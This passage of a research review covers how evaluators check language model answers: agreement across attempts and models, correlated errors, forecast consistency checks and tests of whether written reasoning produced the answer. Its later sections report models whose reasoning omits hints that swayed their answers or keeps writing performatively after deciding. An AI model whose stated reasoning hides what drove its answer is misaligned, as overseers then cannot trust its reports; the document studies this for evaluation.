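| **Inconsistent** | 1,577 | 801 | 2,378 | 34% |
| **All** | 21,156 | 2,014 | 23,170 | 8.7% |

Keeping only the consistent answers cuts the error rate by a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%. But 1,213 of the 2,014 errors, or 60%, are among the answers kept. The filter can lower the error rate and still miss most errors because it keeps nearly 90% of all answers.

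A stricter threshold hardly helps. Zhang and colleagues found that consistent errors made up 7.2% of all answers at a threshold of 0.5 and still 5.05% at 1.0, and concluded that most of these errors are not borderline cases. The scoring rule partly explains why the rate falls so little. For multiple-choice questions, the score is 1 − H/log n, where n is the number of answers and H is their entropy, a measure of how spread out they are. With four answers, the score is 1 if all agree and 0.59 if three do, with no possible score in between. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 1.0 therefore has no effect on these questions, because both thresholds require all four answers to agree.

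The share of errors that were consistent also varied with the material. It was 48% on the easier analyst exam, 58% on the harder one and 60% on the technicians' exam. It was 83% on FinQA, even though FinQA's answers are free-form numbers, so wrong answers have more room to differ. Perhaps a model that takes a figure from the wrong row of a table tends to do so every time. An evaluator cannot assume that agreement is stronger evidence of a correct answer just because many answers are possible.

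### Asking other models

If one model keeps repeating a mistake, another model may not make it. The Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785, shows how asking more models could help. If voters choose between two answers, each is right more than half the time, and they err independently, then a majority vote becomes more accurate as voters are added, and its accuracy approaches 100%.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On a second collection, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at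 random. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But errors were more alike when the models came from the same company, shared an architecture or were both more accurate. The strongest models, which an evaluator would most want to consult, are therefore poor checks on one another.

In the finance study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had 159 consistent errors in common among 4,264 shared items. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the models would have had about 45 errors in common if they erred independently, so the overlap was 3.5 times as large. However, the baseline of 45 seems to include all errors, not just consistent ones. The two models had 282 errors in common in total, about 6.3 times that baseline.

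Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate at which both do so is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, both would accept 0.5% of false claims. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors would raise this to about 2.5%. If the weaker model shared all of the better model's errors, the figure would be 5%, and asking the weaker model would catch none of them.

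In a study by Gorbett and colleagues, choosing models from different families did little to keep them from accepting the same false claims, and each model's accuracy mattered more than its family. They had 15 open models judge the same claims and read the judgements with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

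### How many independent votes there are

Nine models that share many errors provide less evidence than nine independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures how much less with a formula from survey statistics. If k votes have an average pairwise correlation φ between their errors, the variance of their average is 1 + (k − 1)φ times what it would be if they were independent. The panel is therefore worth

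k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, a task on which 100 people had already labelled each item. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. However many models with this correlation the evaluator adds, the total can never exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, and its best single member was right on 71.8%. If the models had made errors independently at the same rates, the majority would have been right on about 94%. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were right on 290 of those, or 90.9%. Unanimity was therefore good evidence, but a simple calculation that assumed independent errors would have put accuracy at 99.99%. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed,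 so some of the "errors" are minority opinions about ambiguous sentences.

*SynthAVE* (2026) found a similar ceiling for labelling products in online shops. Its 21 judges, which combined various models and prompts, were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new prompt helped less than adding a new family. This panel did outperform each of its members.

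### Estimating reliability from agreement alone

Plain voting counts a weak model as much as a strong one. With a calibration set, the evaluator could weight each model by its record. Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate error rates without knowing the right answers, using only patterns of agreement. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) applies a simplified version of their method to language models.

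They assume that each question has one true answer, which nobody sees. Each model gives that answer with a fixed probability π, its reliability, and otherwise picks one of the m other candidates at random, each equally likely. They also assume that, given the true answer, the models err independently.

If the evaluator knew the reliabilities, the probability of each candidate would follow. If the evaluator knew the true answers, counting would give the reliabilities. Knowing neither, the method starts with a guess at the reliabilities and repeats two steps, a procedure called expectation maximisation (EM):

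1. For each question, give every candidate a score by multiplying together π for each model that chose it and (1 − π)/m for each model that did not. Scale the scores so that they add up to 1. They are now the probabilities that each candidate is the true answer.
2. Set each model's π to the average probability, over all the questions, of the answers it gave.

When the estimates stop changing, each model gets a weight of log(πm/(1 − π)), and the answer with the most total weight wins. A model that does worse than random guessing gets a negative weight, so its vote counts against the answer it chose.

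Suppose models A, B and C answer many yes/no questions. A is right 90% of the time and B and C are each right 70% of the time. The evaluator doesn't know this, but sees that all three agree on 45% of the questions, A disagrees with the other two on 13%, and B and C each do so on 21%. If the evaluator first guesses that every model is right 60% of the time, step 1 gives a unanimous answer a 77% chance of being right and a two-to-one majority answer a 60% chance. Step 2 then raises the estimate of A's reliability to 65% and the estimates for B and C to just under 64%, because A is in the minority less often. Repeating both steps many times brings the estimates to 90%, 70% and 70%.

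With three models and two possible answers, the evaluator can also get there directly. Two independent models with reliabilities π₁ and π₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is c = π₁π₂ + (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂). If s stands for 2π − 1, this rearranges to 2c − 1 = s₁s₂. A agrees with B and with C on 66% of the questions, and B agrees with C on 58%, so

- s for A times s for B is 0.32,
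- s for A times s for C is 0.32,
- s for B times s for C is 0.16.

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the last gives 0.64 for the square of A's s. So s is 0.8 and A's reliability is 90%. (It could also be −0.8, so the evaluator has to assume that the models do better than guessing.)

With natural logarithms, A's weight is 2.20 and the other two models have weights of 0.85 each. If A answers no and the other two answer yes, the weighted vote favors no by 2.20 to 1.69, and no has a 62% chance of being right. A plain majority vote would have chosen yes.

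Rozza and colleagues tried the method on nine small models, none larger than 3 billion parameters, and 1,560 questions. When each model answered once, plain voting got 63.0% right and voting with the estimated weights got 72.3%. When the method used the full spread of each model's answers over eight attempts, it got 76.9%, compared with 75.0% for the best single model. Weights based on known answers, applied to the same spread, got 76.2%.

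Kohli gained much less from the same family of methods. Dawid and Skene's method and weighting votes by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and what independent voters would have achieved. The gain was probably smaller because Kohli's models were all about equally good, with error rates between 28% and 36%. In Rozza and colleagues' panel, plain voting scored 12 points below the best model, so learning which models to trust could improve accuracy much more.

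### When the models share an error

Suppose B and C are each still right 70% of the time, but they tend to make the same mistakes. Both are right on 65% of the questions, both are wrong on 25%, and they differ on 10%. A's mistakes are still independent of theirs, so it agrees with each of them on 66% of the questions, as before. But B and C now agree on 90%, so the product of their s values appears to be 0.8 instead of 0.16.

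| Model | Actual reliability | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when B and C share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 68% |
| B | 70% | 70% | 95% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 95% |

The method now mistakes the best model for the worst. When B and C agree on one answer and A gives the other, it estimates a more than 99% chance that B and C are right, but they are right in only 22% of such cases. The evaluator cannot detect this error from the answers, because three independent models that actually had the wrong reliabilities in the last column would produce exactly the same pattern of agreement.

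Models in real panels also share errors. When two of Rozza and colleagues' models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, by 10 percentage points for related models and 12 for unrelated ones. The method for combining their answers still chose well, but the average probability it assigned to its answers was 99.1%, while only 76.9% of them were right. Adding a term for shared errors to its statistical model did not improve its accuracy. An evaluator can use such a method to choose between answers, but should not treat its probabilities as the chance that an answer is right.

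The method can also fail badly on small panels. When Rozza and colleagues counted each model's eight attempts as a single piece of evidence, the method estimated that every model was usually wrong on 58 of 84 three-model panels, and accuracy on those panels averaged 15.8%. Counting each attempt separately prevented this in their main runs. The evaluator can catch most such failures without knowing any correct answers, by checking how often the method agrees with a plain vote. On one split of the questions, the method agreed with the vote 17% of the time when it had failed this way and 67% of the time otherwise.

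Asking one model many times does not create more independent raters. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that when each of seven open models judged the same item repeatedly, its judgements were strongly correlated. If the evaluator entered ten attempts by one model as ten raters, the method would rate them all highly because they agreed with each other.

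Dropping the independence assumption avoids these false conclusions. But according to *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026), if the models' errors may depend on one another in any way, the answers can only place bounds on each model's reliability. To get a definite figure, the evaluator needs a calibration set, which also shows how often the models are wrong together.

### Using agreement and disagreement

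In the finance study, 92.5% of right answers were consistent, but so were 60% of wrong ones. Consistency was therefore only about 1.5 times as common among right answers as among wrong ones. Inconsistency was stronger evidence, since it was 5.3 times as common among wrong answers. An evaluator has good reason to look more closely if a model changes its answer when the question is reworded, but should become only a little more confident if the answer stays the same.

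Disagreement can also help with the audit, since the point where two attempts diverge in their reasoning is a good place to start looking for an error. Stopping once attempts agree can at least save money. In a simulation on the attempts already collected, Ding stopped asking once a consensus had formed, which took an average of 20 attempts instead of 50 and gave the same error rate.

How strongly agreement indicates a right answer depends on the model and the questions. For GPT-4.1 mini reasoning step by step on GPQA-Diamond, high agreement was about 1.9 times as common among right answers as among wrong ones. For GPT-4.1, it was only about 1.2 times as common. Zhang and colleagues recommend using a small labelled sample to measure what share of errors are consistent before relying on agreement in a new field. But at an error rate of 8.7%, 200 questions would yield only about 17 errors.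 If the true share of consistent errors were 60%, the measured share could easily be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

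## Checking answers to related questions against each other

An evaluator can check a model's consistency by rewording a question, which leaves the right answer unchanged, or by asking a different question whose answer is tied to the first. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model forecasts a 40% chance that a candidate wins an election by at least one point and a 50% chance that the candidate wins by at least five. An evaluator can tell before the election that the forecasts can't both be right, because every win by at least five points is also a win by at least one.

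The founding paper on such checks is *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, by Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023). They look for related questions whose correct answers must also be related in a known way. If the model's answers break that relation, at least one of them is wrong.

Passing a check is much weaker evidence than failing one, because a false view can be coherent. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. No check of this kind would find a contradiction in those forecasts.

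### Relations an evaluator can use

| Relation | What must hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | Women will hold more than half of US Senate seats in 2035, or they will not |
| Monotonicity | A broader event is at least as likely as a narrower one, and a running total never falls | The number of people who have ever climbed Everest cannot be lower in 2036 than in 2032 |
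| Conjunction | "A and B" is no likelier than A or B alone, and no less likely than their sum minus 100% | If rain has an 80% chance on Saturday and 70% on Sunday, rain on both days has a chance between 50% and 70% |
| Conditional probability | The chance of A, times the chance of B if A happens, is the chance of both | The forecasts worked through below |
| Symmetry | A change that makes no difference to the problem makes none to the answer | Swapping the colours in a chess position, along with whose turn it is |
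| Units | Answers in different units convert into each other | 20 metres per second is 72 kilometres per hour |
| Limiting cases | A general formula gives the known result in an extreme case | A ball thrown straight up on level ground lands zero metres away |

Limiting cases are unusual because the evaluator already knows one of the answers. If a formula for the horizontal distance a ball travels doesn't give zero for a vertical throw, the formula is wrong. But a formula that always gives double the correct distance would also pass this test.

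### A violation worked through

Suppose a model gives event A a 60% chance, B a 50% chance if A happens, and "A and B" a 40% chance. By the product rule, the first two forecasts imply a 30% chance that both events happen, not 40%.

If the model were willing to bet at these odds, a trader could profit whatever happened. A ticket that pays $1 if A happens would cost $0.60, and one that pays $1 if both A and B happen would cost $0.40. A $1 ticket on "B if A" would cost $0.50, refunded if A does not happen. The trader sells the model a ticket on both events and buys from it a ticket on "B if A" and half a ticket on A.

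| What happens | Ticket on both, sold | Ticket on "B if A", bought | Half ticket on A, bought | Trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −$0.60 | +$0.50 | +$0.20 | $0.10 |
| A but not B | +$0.40 | −$0.50 | +$0.20 | $0.10 |
| Not A | +$0.40 | $0 | −$0.30 | $0.10 |

The election forecasts are even easier to exploit. The trader buys the ticket on a one-point win for $0.40 and sells the one on a five-point win for $0.50. The profit is $0.10, or $1.10 if the margin falls between one and five points. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) shows that the guaranteed profit in such cases is at least the gap between the two prices.

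A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a profit. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) builds on Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a set of probabilities allows no Dutch book if and only if some probability distribution fits them all. Answers that pass every possible check are therefore consistent with each other, but they may still be wrong.

At least one of the three forecasts must be off by more than 4 percentage points. If all three were within 4 points of the truth, A would have at most a 64% chance and "B if A" at most 54%, so the chance of both would be at most 35%. But the 40% forecast for both would put that chance at 36% or more. The arithmetic doesn't determine which forecast is wrong, because lowering the 40% to 30%, raising the 60% to 80%, or raising the 50% to 67% would each remove the contradiction.

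### Chess positions, forecasts and bail

Fluri and colleagues began with Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person and scores positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. They generated 200,000 positions without pawns and rotated or reflected the board, which should not change the score. Pawns would break the symmetry because they move in only one direction. On 400,000 positions from real games, they swapped the two sides, played the only legal move if there was just one, or played the move Leela recommended.

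The score changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of the tests that turned the board, 0.2% of those with recommended moves, 0.05% of those with forced moves and 0.01% of those that swapped the sides. These rare failures can be serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%, but its estimate fell to zero after Black played the move Leela recommended.

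The failure rate also depends on how the evaluator chooses test cases. A search that gradually altered positions to make the contradictions larger found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. The researchers saw a similar effect with a model that predicts whether a court will find a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed the model's prediction, but rewording the fact it weighted most heavily flipped half of its "no violation" predictions.

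The forecasting experiment used 380 questions with 1,220 variants. The table gives the share of tests in which two models from 2023 broke a rule by more than a set threshold.

| Check | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Under Bayes' rule, the chance of A times the chance of "B if A" must equal the chance of B times the chance of "A if B", since both products are the chance that A and B both happen. GPT-4 improved least on this check, but the check also had a stricter threshold. A gap of 0.04 between the two products counted as a violation, whereas the two forecasts in a negation test had to add up to less than 80% or more than 120%.

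The legal test used the records of 1,560 criminal suspects. GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant each one bail, then decided again after the researchers made the record better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), it denied bail to the real suspect but granted it to an otherwise identical one with a worse record. Fluri and colleagues suggest the rate was low because each case had only a few features, which a model can handle with a simple rule. Even a bad rule can pass this test, since a judge who denied everyone bail would never fail it.

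### Whether consistent forecasters are accurate

A forecaster's contradictions can be found immediately, but its accuracy may take years to measure. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether a model's contradictions predict its accuracy. They put groups of related questions to eight models, asking each question separately, and applied ten checks to the answers. They measured each contradiction by the profit it would guarantee a trader. They tolerated small gaps because a model's forecasts vary slightly from one run to the next. Forecasts of 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite were just enough to count as a violation.

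They then compared these scores with accuracy on questions whose outcomes were known. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that accuracy worsened exactly in step with the contradictions.

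| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions written from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability (the product rule) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Monotonicity | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The product rule was a better guide to forecasting accuracy than the models' error rates on MMLU (a general knowledge test), which had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. Negation was an unreliable guide, and on the news questions, forecasters that did better on it tended to be less accurate. The study covered few forecasters and left out any that did worse than always answering 50%. Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so an evaluator who already knows which model is stronger may learn little from checking consistency.

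Andrews and Sarkar found a similar pattern in 15 newer models. They showed each model a stock's last 60 daily returns without naming the stock, then asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. They combined the ranges into 14 events and asked each question in a separate conversation. From the answers, they calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee per dollar staked. At least one of the 14 probabilities must be wrong by at least this amount.

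The average was 0.2 cents for gpt-oss-120B, the most coherent model, and 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but the coherence and accuracy rankings had a correlation of 0.91. Some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training, which could have affected their accuracy scores.

Asking the same question again would not have exposed most of these contradictions. When gpt-oss-120B answered each question five times, 95% of its answers were the same every time. But when it was given all 14 questions at once, the contradictions almost disappeared. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models were likewise highly consistent across the possible outcomes of a single forecasting event. A model given related questions together can adjust its numbers to fit each other, so an evaluator testing for contradictions should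 ask them separately. The evaluator should also keep the rest of the prompt the same, since even irrelevant remarks, such as a user's guess of "around 70%", made gpt-oss-120B less coherent.

These correlations compare forecasters, so they help an evaluator choose a model but do not show how likely a particular consistent answer is to be right.

### Making answers consistent

Removing the contradictions from a model's forecasts may not improve their accuracy, even if consistent forecasters are more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o mini by replacing its forecasts with the consistent ones that a trader would bet on. The new forecasts were more consistent on the checks used to adjust them, but they were not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate. Consistency alone doesn't make forecasts accurate, since a model could pass the negation check by answering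 50% to everything.

Fluri and colleagues had seen a related problem when they told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. The rate of inconsistent answers to a question and its opposite fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but the rate of inconsistent answers to rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

The election example shows why adjusting the numbers alone is risky. The smallest change that makes 40% and 50% consistent is to set both to 45%. If the true chances were 50% and 40%, this would improve both forecasts. If they were 40% and 30%, it would make the first forecast wrong when it had been exactly right.

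Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of reconciling forecasts that GPT-5.1 made using web search. They generated related questions for each of 1,587 forecasting questions and measured how much each method changed the Brier score on the original questions.

| Method | Change in Brier score (negative is better) | Contradictions left |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent numbers | −2.8% | None |
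| Ask a language model without special training to reconcile them | +4.0% | None |
| Average ten forecasts of the same question | −6.6% | About half |
| Train a model to reconcile them using the reasoning behind each | −9.3% | Less than a fifth |

The most accurate method was not the most consistent one. Most of its benefit depended on the reasoning, since the improvement was only 2.7% when the trained model saw the forecasts alone. The reasoning behind one election forecast might concentrate on party politics and the other on the economy, and a reader who sees both has more information than either number provides. An evaluator who finds a contradiction can likewise compare the two reasoning traces and look for a fact or assumption that appears in only one.

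Training for accuracy does not guarantee consistency either. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the outcomes of about 52,000 questions drawn from the news. Its forecasts became more accurate, and its contradictions shrank by 15% overall but grew by 46% on the negation check.

Some researchers want to train models directly for consistency. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many failures show up only when someone compares a model's answers to related questions. They concede that a model could satisfy a consistency measure by being so cautious that it never contradicts itself, so they recommend also rewarding helpful, specific answers. If developers train models this way, passing consistency checks will be weaker evidence of accuracy.

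### Whether a model recognises its own work

An evaluator can also compare how a model performs on two tasks that use the same knowledge. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models produce something with a specified property and then judge whether the result had it. The tests covered 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule and heart attacks. The table gives average agreement between the two steps for four of the twelve tests, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

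| What the model writes | What it must then do | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| An example of a concept | Judge whether it is an example | 0.89 |
| A right answer with a flawed explanation | Judge whether the explanation is valid | 0.58 |
| A multiple-choice question changed so that no original option is right | Choose "none of the above" | 0.40 |
| A right answer with an incomplete explanation | Judge whether the explanation is complete | −0.08 |

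The second and fourth tests are directly relevant to flawed-but-correct solutions. Models often failed to recognise a flaw they had just been told to plant, and did no better than chance with gaps. GPT-4o had perfect agreement on the flawed explanations while GPT-5 was near chance, though each model's score comes from a small number of attempts. A disagreement may occur because the model missed the flaw, or because it wrote a sound explanation by mistake and judged it correctly.

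Mancoridis and Hitzig found that models with higher agreement more often repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed, even after they accounted for the models' accuracy on medical exam questions. The result is based on only ten models. Within a single model, higher agreement on a concept did not predict more mistakes involving it.

This seems to contradict the forecasting studies, where more consistent models were more accurate, but the tests measure different things. A model must give three numbers that fit together to satisfy the product rule. It may only have to approve of its earlier work to agree with it, and a model that approves too readily will miss its own mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that they could not fully separate consistent use of a concept from a general tendency to say yes.

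### Round trips

In a round-trip test, a model transforms something and then reverses the change. Hong, Yu and You (2025), in *ConsistencyChecker*, had models translate an English paragraph into another language and back three times, then measured how close the last version was to the first. For code, they had the model rewrite a program to work differently and then change it back, and they compared the outputs of the original and final programs on the same 20 inputs. Neither test needs a reference translation or a program known to be correct.

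The translation scores correlated above 0.7 with the 2024 rankings from WMT, an annual translation competition. But a model that left the paragraph in English would complete the round trip perfectly. Similarly, a program that was wrong at the start would pass if it gave the same wrong outputs at the end. If the text does change, the evaluator still has to find out whether the error arose on the way out or on the way back.

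### Stating the relation correctly

A contradiction between answers shows that at least one is wrong only if the evaluator is right about how the questions are related. If a model's forecasts for a Republican and a Democratic victory add up to 110%, at least one is too high. If they add up to 97%, there may be no contradiction, because someone else could win. Fluri and colleagues wrongly assumed that the men's 100-metre world record can never get slower. Officials can annul a record, as they did with Ben Johnson's 1987 time after he admitted doping.

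Yuan and colleagues had one model write the related questions and another check them. The checker rejected 1 of 1,581 negations and 35 of 404 sets of outcomes that were meant to cover every possibility exactly once. People then reviewed 50 approved examples of each of three relations and found no mistakes. Finding none in 50 examples is still compatible with an error rate of up to 5.8%, because at that rate a sample of 50 would contain no mistakes 5% of the time.

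An evaluator's small error rate matters more as models improve and contradict themselves less often. Suppose a model contradicts itself on 3% of correctly stated pairs of questions, and the evaluator has misstated the relation in another 3% of pairs. If the misstated pairs all look like contradictions, about half of the apparent contradictions will be the evaluator's mistakes. Pres and colleagues reply to this kind of worry that it is often easier to state how two answers should relate than to state what either should be. That is plausible for a negation or a change of units, but less so when the evaluator has to list every way an election could end.

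## Testing whether the written reasoning produced the answer

An evaluator who has checked the whole argument and found it sound can accept the conclusion even if the trace is not faithful to how the model reached it. But a complete check is often impossible, because some steps rest on facts the evaluator cannot look up or because the model has left out something that influenced it. Suppose a lawyer asks a model whether a contract clause is enforceable and adds that she thinks it is. The model agrees and gives five plausible reasons. If it would have given five equally plausible reasons for the opposite view had she said she thought the clause was unenforceable, its agreement is almost no evidence that the clause is enforceable. She then needs to know whether the trace is faithful. She also needs to know this if she wants to use the trace to predict how the model will judge the next contract.

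Researchers test faithfulness by changing the question or the written reasoning and seeing what happens to the answer. Two papers from 2023 established these methods. As Barez and colleagues recount, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts containing example questions whose right answers all had the same letter. The models often chose that letter for the new question too, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern. The essay *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes this as a feature of the prompt affecting the answer without appearing in the written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues instead altered the reasoning, in four ways that Mehta (2026) lists in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*.

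### Five tests on a small example

Suppose a model is asked to multiply 23 by 17 and writes "20 × 17 = 340. 3 × 17 = 51. 340 + 51 = 391." An evaluator who can edit the trace and have the model continue from it could run the first four of these tests. For the fifth, the evaluator only needs to change the question.

1. **Cut the trace short.** Delete everything after the first sentence and make the model answer at once. If it already answers 391, it did not need the other two sentences.
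2. **Insert an error.** Change 51 to 61 and let the model continue. If it answers 401, it used that step.
3. **Paraphrase.** Reword the trace but keep its meaning. If the answer changes, the model was relying on something in the exact wording that a reader would not notice.
4. **Use filler.** Replace the trace with a row of dots. If the model still answers 391, it did not need the content of the text.
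5. **Plant a hint.** Add to the question that a professor thinks the answer is 401. If the model switches to 401 and its trace does not mention the professor, the trace has left out a cause.

Each of these results can have another explanation. A model that can do the sum without writing anything down will answer 391 straight away, even if the written sum accurately describes its method. A model that corrects the false 61 will also answer 391. That is good reasoning, but an evaluator who doesn't read what the model wrote next would count the step as unused. A clumsy paraphrase can change the meaning. A row of dots is unlike the text a model normally continues from, so the dots themselves may cause a wrong answer. Mehta adds that demanding an immediate answer may change how the model processes the question.

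Mehta used the simplest version of the first test on 100 primary-school problems, comparing each model's answers with and without reasoning. The reasoning counted as faithful if the two answers differed, even if it had made a right answer wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.27 with one attempt per problem and 0.89 with five. More attempts should not change the average, so the rise probably comes from a measurement fault, such as how the program extracted answers.

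### How early the model settles on an answer

An evaluator can cut a reasoning trace at many points and force the model to answer at each one. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) did this with five models and found that 41% to 52% of the reasoning came after the model first reached its final answer. Some of that text may still have mattered, because the count starts the first time a forced answer matches the final one, even if the model gives other answers afterwards. Much of the later text also rechecks the answer, which would be useful whenever the model had made a mistake.

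In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared what a model could already answer partway through its reasoning with what a reader could tell from the text. They cut traces by DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B at many points and predicted the final answer in three ways: forcing the model to answer, using a probe on its internal activations, and having Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far and name the answer if the text had indicated one.

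On MMLU-Redux, a set of mostly general-knowledge questions, forced answers and probes predicted the final answer well from the start, long before the reader could. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative because the model keeps writing as if it were undecided. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved at more similar rates. The table shows the average difference between the rate at which the reader's accuracy rose and the rate for the other method. Zero means the rates were equal.

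| Model and questions | Probe compared with reader | Forced answer compared with reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, general knowledge | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, hard science | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120B, general knowledge | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120B, hard science | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The later text seldom changed the answer to an easy question. Stopping the model as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the text on general knowledge and 30% on hard science, with similar accuracy. This is somewhat reassuring for an evaluator, who needs the trace most on hard questions. But whether a question is hard depends on the model. On the same general-knowledge questions, probes could predict the full-size DeepSeek-R1's answers much earlier than those of a 1.5-billion-parameter version. So a stronger model may write out steps that it doesn't need but a weaker one does.

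Boppana and colleagues also found that models backtracked or announced a sudden realisation almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot. Backtracking is therefore some evidence that the model was uncertain about the question. However, the written change of mind did not consistently happen at the same time as the internal one.

The truncation test can fail completely if the prompt contains the answer. With an answer key in its prompt, a tutoring model answered 998 of 1,000 primary-school problems correctly before writing any explanation. When forced to answer after the first tenth of its explanation, it was right 99.7% of the time with the key still in the prompt. With the key removed, it was right only 12.6% of the time from the same openings, about the same as from openings written without a key. Evaluators should therefore remove answer keys and suggested answers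 from the prompt before forcing an answer. Passing the test with the key removed does not show that the key had no influence, because the model often copied wrong keys into its final answers.

### How much each step matters

A long trace can contain some steps that the model uses and others that it ignores. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, altered the numbers in one step at a time and measured how much this changed the probability of the model's final answer. They did so once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in the earlier steps altered too. If the two changes are a and b, the step's score is

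½(|a| + |b|).

The second measurement is needed because a model can often repair a damaged step when the earlier steps are intact. Suppose that altering a step lowers the probability of the final answer from 98% to 96% when the earlier steps are intact, but from 50% to 10% when they are altered too. The score is the average of the two drops, ½(0.02 + 0.40) = 0.21. The first measurement alone would give 0.02, and the step would seem to have almost no effect on the answer.

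Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if altering it changes the probability by half a percentage point or less on average (a score of 0.005 or less). On competition problems from MATH, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, as were about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. The score picks out steps the model can do without. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron's traces barely reduced its accuracy, whereas removing high-scoring steps reduced it quickly.

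A low score does not mean that a step is false or unnecessary to the argument. A reader may need the step to follow the argument even if the model would have reached the answer without writing it. One decorative step was a check at the end of a trigonometry problem, after the model had already derived the answer, cot x. The altered numbers made the check meaningless, but the derivation was sound, so it was reasonable for the model to ignore the check.

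More worryingly, when Zhao and colleagues altered the earlier steps but left a correct check in place, models sometimes ignored the check and gave the wrong answer. The researchers then shifted the models' internal activations towards the pattern they had found in steps that models do use, which at best recovered the right answer in about 51% of these cases. So a sentence such as "let me verify this" is weak evidence that the model would have caught a mistake, and an evaluator should redo the check instead of counting it as a second opinion. Zhao and colleagues describe their method as approximate and best suited to mathematics.

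Changing a question in ways too small for a reader to notice can also make a model's explanation inconsistent or nonsensical while its answer stays right. This happens more often with commonsense and multi-step questions than with logic questions.

### Hints that go unmentioned

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions, such as a professor's opinion or an answer in the file's metadata. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

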